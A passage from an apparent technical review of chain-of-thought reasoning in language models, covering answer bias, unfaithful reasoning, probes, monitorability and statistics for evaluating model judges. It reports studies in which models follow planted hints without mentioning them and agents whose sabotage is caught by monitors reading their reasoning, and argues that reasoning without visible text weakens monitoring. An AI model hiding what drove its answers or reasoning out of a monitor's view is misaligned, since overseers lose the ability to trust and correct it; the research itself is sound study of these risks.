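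They didn't test any reasoning models, so we don't yet know whether written reasoning weakens this kind of pattern. A chain that restates the question in different words might help, unless the sentence form has already determined what the chain says.

### The same reply to a question and its reverse

Some models lean towards "yes" or "no" on certain kinds of question, whatever the facts. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) measured this by asking whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. They made 4,834 such pairs about dates, lengths, locations and similar properties. They compared fairly obscure things with close but clearly different values, so the correct answer to exactly one question in each pair was "yes".

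Each model reasoned step by step and answered every question ten times. A pair counted as biased if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least five points.
3. The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

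| Model | Trained to reason at length | Biased pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 7.42% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | – | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 reasoning tokens | Yes | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.14% |
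| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | Yes | 0.04% |

Turning on reasoning nearly eliminated the bias in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's R1 had less of it than the company's ordinary model, V3. But QwQ-32B, also a reasoning model, still had a noticeable bias, while GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, had the same bias as R1, 0.37%.

Claude's lowest rate is partly due to caution. With the smaller limit, it gave at least one reply of "unknown" or similar on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% at the larger limit. In the longer chains, it invented reasons to answer yes or no to some of the questions it had previously declined.

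The rates also exclude milder biases because they use a strict threshold. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected 100 responses per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, about 76% of the biased pairs still qualified as biased, so most were not due to the small sample size.

One pair of questions compares the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 responses, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" in 126 of 200, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other pairs, models changed a fact, such as a film's release date, so that the same answer would fit both questions.

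Taking more samples wouldn't correct the answer about the salt flat. At most 37% of the responses are right, so the majority answer among 21 samples is right at most about 11% of the time, and among 101 samples at most about 0.4% of the time. Asking the reverse question works much better. When Gemini wrongly answers that the salt flat is not south of the river, it will almost always answer "no" to the reverse question too, and the two answers can't both be right. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, but it gives the user a reason to check a map.

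Arcuschin and colleagues think that models often settle on an answer first and then produce arguments for it. Their evidence is that they could partly predict the bias from the model's internal state before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that different wordings may instead cause the model to retrieve different facts, which then lead to different answers. Either way, the question's wording affects the reasoning the model writes, and sampling again with the same wording doesn't remove that effect.

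### Flawed tests and newer models

Some well-known evidence against reasoning models has not held up. In 2025, Apple researchers reported in "The Illusion of Thinking" that accuracy on four kinds of puzzle collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain complexity. Malek and colleagues note that the test included unsolvable puzzles and may have ignored limits on how much a model could write. A model can't list thousands of moves if the software cuts off its output, even if it has worked out the solution. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also attribute the collapse to the experimental set-up and call it an "agentic gap" rather than a limit on reasoning.

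Malek and colleagues found that accuracy fell as their own tasks became longer, so correcting Apple's test wouldn't remove every such decline. But longer tasks leave more room for ordinary slips, which are different from repeating a familiar solution.

Newer models may not have the original problem at all. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes Apple's results to a training quirk in now-obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it. The article also reports that a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem in May 2026. This was a famous open question in mathematics, so the model had no existing solution to repeat.

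Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group at Arizona State University ran the experiments on ReAct and Blocksworld, accepts that result but doubts the usual explanation for it. He hypothesizes that models perform "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning. On this view, the written text helps a model predict steps that resemble a solution, much as muttering related words can jog a person's memory. Training on problems with checkable answers lets the model carry such steps further, without necessarily teaching it the general procedure.

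A model that produces a new proof probably didn't retrieve it as one stored answer, but it may have skilfully combined many stored steps. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, says in the same article that he wants a system to apply a procedure reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Matched problems test this more directly than hard problems do. A system that applies the procedure should handle 15, 15 and 17 chameleons at least as easily as 13, 15 and 17, and a shift of 12 as well as a shift of 13. Solving an open problem is evidence of great ability, but a trivial question that resembles a famous one might still mislead the same model.

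### Ways to break a pattern

An outside observation can break a pattern by adding text the model didn't generate, as Wikipedia's page on *Reign Over Me* did for PaLM. Searching is less likely to help with an altered puzzle, because the results will probably be about the original puzzle and may strengthen the pattern.

A program is better suited to tasks with a fixed procedure. Code that decodes a cipher handles a shift of 12 the same way as a shift of 13, and STAZ the same way as STAY. For this reason, McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components that run Python to models like o1. But the model can still repeat a learned pattern when it writes the program. If it enters 13 purple chameleons from memory instead of the number given, the code will solve a different puzzle. The inputs therefore need checking even when the calculation doesn't.

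Restating the problem can raise accuracy substantially without any outside source. When Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 an equivalent version of the cipher task that used numbers instead of letters, its accuracy rose from an average of 32% to nearly 100%. GPT-4 could evidently do the arithmetic but had trouble doing it with letters and words.

Better instructions can also help. In *Strategy-Induct*, a model saw three example questions without answers, wrote a strategy for each, and turned these strategies into general instructions for the task. With these instructions, accuracy on the cipher questions rose from 44.2% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1 405B and from 30.4% to 57.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The gains were larger at the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. But GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 66.6%, so instructions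 that a model writes for itself need testing before use.

Restating a puzzle or word problem means changing the names and setting while keeping every quantity and condition. If the model does this, it may turn the problem into the familiar version, so someone should compare the result with the original question.

Extra samples are also more useful on the restated problem than on the original wording. Suppose that, with a new setting for the cowboy riddle, only two in ten chains started from the old trick instead of nine in ten. A vote among 21 chains would then be right about 99.9% of the time. A user who doesn't know which wording to trust would still see that vote disagree with a vote on the original wording, whereas two 21-chain votes on the original would almost never disagree with each other.

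## Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Whether an argument is valid doesn't depend on how its writer reached the conclusion. If a chain of thought gives 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, a reader can accept 9 as the answer to the cafeteria problem, even if the model had computed that answer before writing the steps.

Some judgements depend on how the model got its answer. Suppose a model recommends one of two job applicants and writes that she has more experience. An employer can confirm this from their CVs, but that doesn't show that the model chose her for her experience. If the model tends to pick whichever applicant comes first in the prompt, the employer can't use its stated reason to predict what it will recommend next time.

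Faithfulness is how closely written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Researchers can't judge this from the text alone, so they often deliberately introduce something that could influence the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023). They ordered the answer options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right one was always (A), or added a remark that suggested an answer. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

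Later versions of the test make it easier to attribute a changed answer to the hint. The version in *CRoS* (2026), which describes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, works like this:

1. Ask the model a question and keep it only if the model answers correctly.
2. Ask again with a hint that suggests a particular wrong answer.
3. Select the cases in which the model switches to that wrong answer.
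4. Have another model read the reasoning and decide whether it acknowledges the hint's influence.

The score is the share of switched answers for which the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning. If a model switches its answer on 50 of 200 questions and acknowledges the hint in 20 of those cases, it scores 40%. The other 150 questions don't count, so the score doesn't measure how often hints change the answer.

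*CRoS* uses open-ended questions because a model could pick the hinted option by chance on a multiple-choice test. With four options, a model that abandoned its correct answer and guessed at random among the other three would pick the hinted one a third of the time.

Anthropic's April 2025 paper "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested how often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Training a Claude model to solve maths and coding problems raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. Anthropic also trained models in six settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

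*Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher rates for a newer group of models, with large differences between types of hint. A Claude Sonnet model and text-matching software each judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Type of hint | Answers the hint influenced | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to text matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with an earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
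| Someone's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading code containing the answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Improperly obtained information | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about opinions, probably because a chain can repeat a professor's opinion without acknowledging that it affected the answer. That is enough for a text match but not for a stricter judge. Since the same reasoning can score 54% or 97% depending on the method, the higher rates in the 2026 experiment don't by themselves show that models have become more faithful. Rates also varied between models, and GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the consistency hint only 16.7% of the time.

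### When the reasoning leaves out the hint

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A chain is usually much shorter than a full account of the computation, so it may leave out one influence and still contain steps that helped produce the answer. The supporting experiments used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

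*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how a hint could influence a model's reasoning step by step. While writing a chain of thought, a model makes many small choices, such as which option to examine first or how much weight to give an objection. A hint can slightly bias each of these choices while every sentence remains plausible.

Small biases in individual steps can matter to the final answer. Suppose a question depends on five judgement calls, and the majority decides between two answers. If each call is equally likely to go either way, each answer wins half the time. If a hint raises the chance of each call going its way to 65%, the hinted answer wins about 76% of the time. The chain would accurately record the calls that determined the answer, but a reader would not learn why so many went the same way.

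Looking for gaps in the logic is therefore a poor way to find a hidden influence. Removing the suspected influence and asking again, as the researchers do, works better. The employer could swap the order of the two applicants, just as asking a question in reverse can expose a leaning towards "yes" or "no".

### Detecting an answer before the reasoning ends

A model may also settle on its answer early and keep writing as if the question were open. Researchers look for this in two main ways. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activations, or they use forced answering, in which they interrupt the reasoning and make the model answer at once.

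Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, compares the probe and the forced answer with a third method in *Reasoning Theater* (2026). In this method, another model reads the reasoning so far and infers which answer it is leading to. Goodfire calls reasoning "performative" to the extent that the probe or the forced answer predicts the final answer better than the other model does. The term doesn't mean that the reasoning model is being deceptive.

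The main experiments used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice tests. On the easier questions from MMLU, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were well above chance from the start of the reasoning, while the reader lagged behind. On one history question, the probe gave the right option a high probability before the end of the prompt. The model still wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through the options several times.

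On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods began with low accuracy and improved together, so a person reading the text would learn about the likely answer about as quickly as someone with access to the activations. Difficulty for the particular model also seemed to matter, since smaller models trained on R1's output used more of their reasoning to reach an answer on MMLU than larger ones did.

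Goodfire also stopped R1's reasoning once the probe was 95% confident. On MMLU, this cut 68% of the tokens and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, it cut 33% with no loss of accuracy. So most of the reasoning on MMLU, the easier test, added little to accuracy, although the small drop suggests that the later reasoning still corrected a few answers.

A probe can succeed by finding information in the model's activations that the model doesn't use. Goodfire's best probe combined activations from many positions in the text and may have worked out part of the answer itself. Probes that used a single position were right at most 31.85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Forced answering avoids this problem because the model itself produces the answer. Its early success on MMLU is consistent with Sprague and colleagues' finding that models often answer such questions almost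 as well without reasoning.

An answer the model settles on early may be right or wrong. The probe predicts which option the model will choose, so the probe's confidence doesn't show whether that option is correct.

### Predicting success before the first word

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a chain of thought would end in a right answer, using the model's internal state before it had written anything. They tested two small models on three sets of maths problems. They balanced each set so that the model got half of the examples right with reasoning, so random guessing would predict the outcome correctly 50% of the time. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older language model, to make the same prediction from the text of the prompt.

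| Model | Problems | Prediction from the text | Prediction from the internal state | Solved without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Algebra | 53.5% | 60.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese school exercises | 66.2% | 69.1% | 25.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Algebra | 60.1% | 64.7% | 26.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 30.5% |
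| Mistral 7B | Chinese school exercises | 65.5% | 67.1% | 23.6% |

The internal state gave better predictions than the text in all six cases, but by only 1.6 to 7.3 points. Each test set had 1,000 problems, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. The question itself apparently contains much of the information that predicts success, such as how hard the problem looks.

The last column suggests that a model's success can be predictable before its answer is settled. Llama solved 9.2% of the algebra problems without written reasoning and 50% with it, so in most cases it probably didn't have the answer at the start. Its internal state may instead have reflected how well the problem suited the methods it had learned.

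More of the reasoning did not always make the probe more accurate. For Llama on Olympiad problems, the probe was 76.4% accurate before the first word of reasoning and 75.9% accurate after the last. On algebra problems, its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 69.4%.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

METR, an AI evaluation organisation, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that a chain of thought may contain enough information for developers to monitor models, even though readers can't take everything in it at face value. METR suggests treating the chain as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning, not as the model's account of itself.

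On this view, written reasoning should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it. People multiplying two six-digit numbers on paper usually have to write down the partial products, where a reader can see them, but they can multiply 6 by 7 whatever they write, or without writing at all. The theory that written steps lengthen the computation supports the same conclusion.

Hint tests support the argument. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that Gemini models could follow a simple hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. When the hint took several steps to use, models that had to leave it out gave the hinted answer hardly more often than they did without the hint. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found that longer reasoning was generally more informative, and that the reinforcement learning they examined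 had not materially reduced how informative the reasoning was.

In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra caught far more sabotage by AI agents when they could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. At a false alarm rate of 1.5%, they caught 56% and 54% of the cases from the actions alone, and both caught 99% when they could also read the reasoning. An agent's reasoning may state outright what it is trying to do, so reasoning may not help as much with spotting other problems, such as a wrong date.

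Even when a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can leave out why it gave the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates "process", the steps a model took, from "influence", the reason it gave a certain answer. A model might need to write out a long calculation to compare two suppliers' costs, and the figures would show its process. But if a remark in the prompt had led it to assume higher delivery costs for one supplier, the calculation could be complete without mentioning the remark. The paper also treats necessity as a matter of degree, since a task may be possible but much harder without written reasoning.

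### More reasoning without visible text

Recent models can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this by how long people take to do tasks that a model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning. That time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026, and for frontier models it had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that pace, it would reach 15 minutes in the second half of 2028.

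GPT-6 Astra probably reached that level by September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without chain-of-thought at 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks. The testers therefore added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail them all. Without this assumption, the estimate from tasks with short answers was 2.5 hours. When the testers instead removed the sets Astra had nearly mastered, that estimate was about nine minutes.

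The scores on individual tests don't depend on such assumptions. Neither model wrote any reasoning in these runs.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition maths by a further 12 points, more than earlier models gained from such filler. A reader could learn nothing about the solution from the added numbers.

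The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar increase. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

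Part of the cause lies in how well a model predicts text before developers train it to follow instructions or reason at length. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that lower perplexity at this stage improves reasoning without written steps. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

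where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th of *N* tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Since developers lower perplexity to make models more capable in general, they are likely to increase unwritten reasoning even if they don't aim to.

Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly. If the report is right, Astra can do more steps in sequence before it writes a token.

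This also limits how far the results from *Reasoning Theater* apply to newer models. R1's reasoning on GPQA Diamond was informative because the questions were hard for R1. Astra answers 89% of them without any written reasoning, so its written reasoning on them might reveal as little about how it reached its answers as R1's did on the easy MMLU questions. Astra still usually fails at Sudoku and KenKen without written steps, so those are more likely to be problems it has to work out in the text.

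## Choosing a checking procedure and measuring whether it works

Many of the results so far varied with the model, the subject or the source of the answers. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer wrong answers when given one generator's reasoning, but far more when given another's. Anyone who depends on a checking procedure therefore has to test it on their own task, with the models and settings they will use.

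### Setting up the test

1. Collect questions typical of the task, including hard ones, and establish the right answers without relying on the models under test.
2. Have the generator answer them, label each answer right or wrong, and save the answers so that every judge sees the same ones.
3. Run each condition on every item several times, changing one thing at a time, such as whether the judge writes reasoning or whether it sees the generator's.
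4. Calculate the false acceptance and false rejection rates separately. Count unreadable replies on their own, because a formatting fault can look like poor judgement.
5. Choose prompts and thresholds on one part of the items, then measure the final error rates on the rest.

To test whether the generator itself should reason, have it answer every question under each condition and compare the shares it gets right.

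Repeated runs reduce the noise from random sampling, but they don't replace more questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions, where going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the paper's formula, no number of runs would bring it below about 6.6.

Runs on the same question are not independent, so evaluators should average them and count each question once. Questions about the same passage are not independent either, and accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error in one reading test. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature (the randomness of sampling) to make results more consistent, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more between questions.

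### Four controls

If answers or verdicts improve with reasoning, the content of the reasoning may not be the cause. Four controls help to find out.

| Control | How to run it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Ask for the answer or verdict alone, or use the lowest effort setting if reasoning can't be turned off | Whether reasoning helps at all |
| Equal-length filler | Replace the reasoning with as many tokens of fixed text, such as counting | Whether extra tokens are enough |
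| Another question's reasoning | Swap in reasoning of similar length and style from a different question | Whether the reasoning has to be about this question |
| Altered questions | Change a detail of a familiar question so that its answer changes | Whether the model is repeating a learned answer |

Filler can improve accuracy by itself. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 models answer arithmetic problems immediately, with or without the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. The numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8% to 81.8%, but made no significant difference to GLM-5. Lists of animals or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on the same task to nearly zero, apparently because the model stopped giving short answers. It is therefore worth trying more than one kind of filler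 and reading some of the replies.

Some commercial models don't let users insert text at the start of a reply, so the model has to write the filler itself, which makes the comparison less controlled. Asking the model for longer reasoning is no substitute, because that changes what it writes as well as how much, as *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) points out.

When a judge reads the generator's reasoning, the replacement text goes into the judge's prompt. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), a study of how models persuade one another, uses a helpful replacement: the conclusion, repeated until the text is as long as the original reasoning. If a judge accepts more wrong answers with this text than with the answer alone, repeating the conclusion is enough to sway it. Another replacement is reasoning from a different question, which should make the judge object. If the judge accepts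 as many answers with this reasoning as with the real reasoning, it is probably not using the argument.

Results from training suggest that the swapped control should include hard questions. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), models trained on reasoning from unrelated problems produced correct plans at least as often as models trained on the proper reasoning. But in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which uses grade-school maths, models trained on swapped reasoning fell far behind as the problems required more operations, a difference that a test with only easy problems could have missed.

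Someone has to work out the answer to each altered question from scratch. It also helps to add a third version with the same logic in an unfamiliar setting, like the chameleon puzzle retold with football fans. You can test a judge by pairing the altered question with the original question's answer. That answer is now wrong, so a judge that passes it has made a false acceptance.

### Telling a difference from chance

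Because both conditions use the same items, the comparison can be paired. McNemar's test, the standard method for right-or-wrong results, uses only the items on which exactly one condition is right. If the conditions don't really differ, each should be right on about half of those items.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items. The new method got eight right that the old one got wrong, and got one wrong that the old one got right. Nine coin tosses split 8–1 or more unevenly about 3.9% of the time, so the difference is just significant at the usual 5% level. This exact test is somewhat too cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends the "mid-p" version, which counts the observed split at half its probability and here gives 2.1%.

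When each item is run several times, its score is an average, so McNemar's test no longer applies. The comparison instead uses the difference between the two conditions' scores on each item. The 95% confidence interval is the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 · *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of items.

For single runs, the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time is about

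2.8 · √(*d*/*n*)

where *d* is the share of items on which the conditions disagree. In an example from *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), two conditions disagree on 35 of 200 items, so the smallest detectable difference is 8.3 points. Finding "no significant difference" there would not rule out a useful gain of five points.

Solving the formula for the number of items shows that detecting a difference δ takes about 7.85 · *d*/δ² items. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculates that distinguishing 65% accuracy from 60% takes 1,028 items when the correlation between the two models' results is 0.30. Three of five common formulas and tools report the number for one group, so if the user adjusts their output for pairing in the obvious way, the result is 515, about half the required number.

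Comparing reasoning with four controls also makes it more likely that at least one result will be "significant" by chance. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which makes it 1.25%. The software described in *evalci* (2026) can apply a less strict correction.

### Two judges and the cost of their mistakes

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Judge A gives its verdict directly. It passes 30% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones. Judge B reasons first. It passes 10% of the wrong answers and rejects 20% of the right ones.

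| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers passed (of 200) | 60 | 20 |
| Right answers rejected (of 800) | 40 | 160 |
| Answers accepted | 820 | 660 |
| Agreement with the truth | 90% | 82% |
| Errors among accepted answers | 7.3% | 3.0% |

Judge A is right more often, but an answer that Judge B accepts is less than half as likely to be wrong as one that Judge A accepts. Which judge is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, Judge A's mistakes add up to 60*k* + 40 units of harm and Judge B's to 20*k* + 160, so B is better when *k* is above 3.

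| Cost of an accepted mistake, in needless rejections | Judge A | Judge B | No judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 180 | 200 |
| 3 | 220 | 220 | 600 |
| 10 | 640 | 360 | 2,000 |

The value of *k* may be high if a rejected answer only makes the generator try again, but close to 1 if it leaves a customer with no answer.

The break-even point also depends on the base rate *b*:

*k* = *b* · (rise in false rejection) / ((1 − *b*) · (fall in false acceptance))

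If the same two judges check a generator that is right 95% of the time, B is the better choice only when an accepted mistake is more than 14 times as bad as a needless rejection. If the generator is right half the time, B is better whenever an accepted mistake is more than 0.75 times as bad as a needless rejection. A better generator can therefore make a strict judge a poor choice, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

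The calculation changes again if a person rechecks every rejected answer and always judges it correctly. That person rechecks 180 answers with Judge A and 340 with Judge B. Using B prevents 40 more mistakes but requires 160 more checks, so it is worth using if preventing one mistake justifies more than four extra checks.

With 1,000 answers, the difference in false acceptance is far too large to be due to chance, no matter how the judges' mistakes overlap. If there were only 50 answers, about ten would be wrong, and Judge A would pass about three of them and Judge B about one. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

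The number of wrong answers needed usually determines how large the test has to be. By the formula above, detecting the 20-point fall in false acceptance takes about 40 to 80 wrong answers, or 200 to 400 answers in total, depending on how often both judges pass the same wrong answers. Detecting the 15-point rise in false rejection takes only about 50 to 90 right answers.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two diagnostic tests. McCray, Titman and colleagues (2017), in *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies*, calculate a sample size for each kind of error and use the larger one. In their pancreatic cancer example, the size needed to compare detection rates ranged from 186 to 598 patients, depending on how much the two tests agreed. They therefore recommend estimating that agreement partway through the study and revising the sample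 size.

Measuring one judge precisely can take more items than showing that two judges differ. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives 692 as the number of cases needed to estimate a 90% detection rate to within five points when 20% of cases are positive. The same number applies to Judge B, which catches 90% of the wrong answers in a set where 20% of the answers are wrong. Collecting a higher share of wrong answers would reduce the total, but agreement and the error rate among accepted answers would then have to be recalculated using the real share.

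A judge's error rates are also useful after the test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use them to estimate how many new, unlabelled answers are right:

share right = (share passed − *FA*) / (1 − *FA* − *FR*)

Judge B passes 66% of the answers, so the estimate is (0.66 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 80%, which matches the generator's true accuracy. Reporting the raw 66% would understate that accuracy by 14 points. The estimate becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance, because the denominator is close to zero. It also assumes that the judge makes mistakes on the new answers at the same rates as before.

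### When a cheap check should hand over to an expensive one

Checking every answer thoroughly may cost too much. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, consider a cheap check that gives each answer a score *w* from 0 to 1, and an expensive one, such as a human expert, whose verdict is final. If *w* is the true probability that the answer is right, the best rule compares three expected costs:

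- Accepting the answer costs (1 − *w*) times the cost of an accepted mistake.
- Rejecting it costs *w* times the cost of a needless rejection.
- The expensive check costs its own price.

Suppose an expert's check costs $2, accepting a wrong answer costs $40, and rejecting a correct one costs $10. Let *w* be the probability that an answer is correct. Rejecting is cheapest when *w* is below 2/10 = 0.20, and accepting is cheapest when it is above 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. Answers in between should go to the expert. For example, accepting an answer with *w* = 0.90 has an expected cost of $4, twice the cost of a check.

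The cheap check's scores have to separate likely right answers from likely wrong ones, as well as being accurate on average. If 80% of answers are right and the check gives every answer 0.80, the scores are accurate on average but don't show which answers need the expert.

Real scores are seldom accurate probabilities, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that doesn't require them to be. The user sets a target for each kind of error, and the algorithm adjusts the two thresholds as results from the stronger check come in. If a wrong answer scored above the acceptance threshold, the threshold rises; if it scored below, the threshold falls slightly. The algorithm also sends the stronger check a small random share of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject on score alone. Without these audits, it might accept wrong answers indefinitely without detecting them. Over a long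 run, the average error rates stay near their targets, but the rates could be much higher on one kind of question.

The algorithm saved the most when the low-compute scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini solved small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time, and a DeepSeek model scored each move.

| Sudoku checks | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
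| Cheap only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Algorithm, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Algorithm, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Expensive only | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With the 1% targets, the algorithm used 46% fewer resource-intensive checks and solved almost as many puzzles. On the hardest MATH problems, it reached 60% accuracy with 2 of these checks per problem. Checking every solution this way reached 63.5% with 2.8 checks per problem. Scores from the less intensive check were less useful on these problems, averaging 0.64 for right solutions and 0.26 for wrong ones, compared with 0.90 and 0.33 on easy problems.

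In both experiments, the expensive check had access to the correct solution. An expert checking a new question wouldn't have that solution, and any mistakes the expert made would also shift the thresholds.

### Rechecking an answer or allowing a longer first attempt

Extra computation can also be used to generate the answer. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared rechecking an answer with letting the model reason longer initially. They used Qwen3-4B with a limit of 4,096 tokens. To recheck an answer, the model had to do at least two checks, such as substituting the answer back into the problem, and change the answer only if a check failed.

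One selective method uses a small classifier to estimate how likely a recheck is to correct the answer. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the model rechecks; otherwise, it keeps its first answer. The alternative was a single attempt limited to 8,192 tokens.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Right answers made wrong (share of all answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Short attempt | 59.0% | 4,313 | – |
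| MATH500 | Always recheck | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| MATH500 | Recheck selectively | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| MATH500 | Longer attempt | 76.0% | 5,124 | – |
| GSM8K | Short attempt | 93.4% | 1,180 | – |
| GSM8K | Always recheck | 93.4% | 2,932 | 1.25% |
| GSM8K | Recheck selectively | 94.5% | 1,335 | 0% |
| GSM8K | Longer attempt | 94.5% | 1,157 | – |

Selective rechecking did at least as well as rechecking everything and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. But the longer attempt was about as accurate and used fewer tokens. On GSM8K, it used slightly fewer tokens than the short attempt because the software made fewer extra calls to extract answers from unfinished reasoning.

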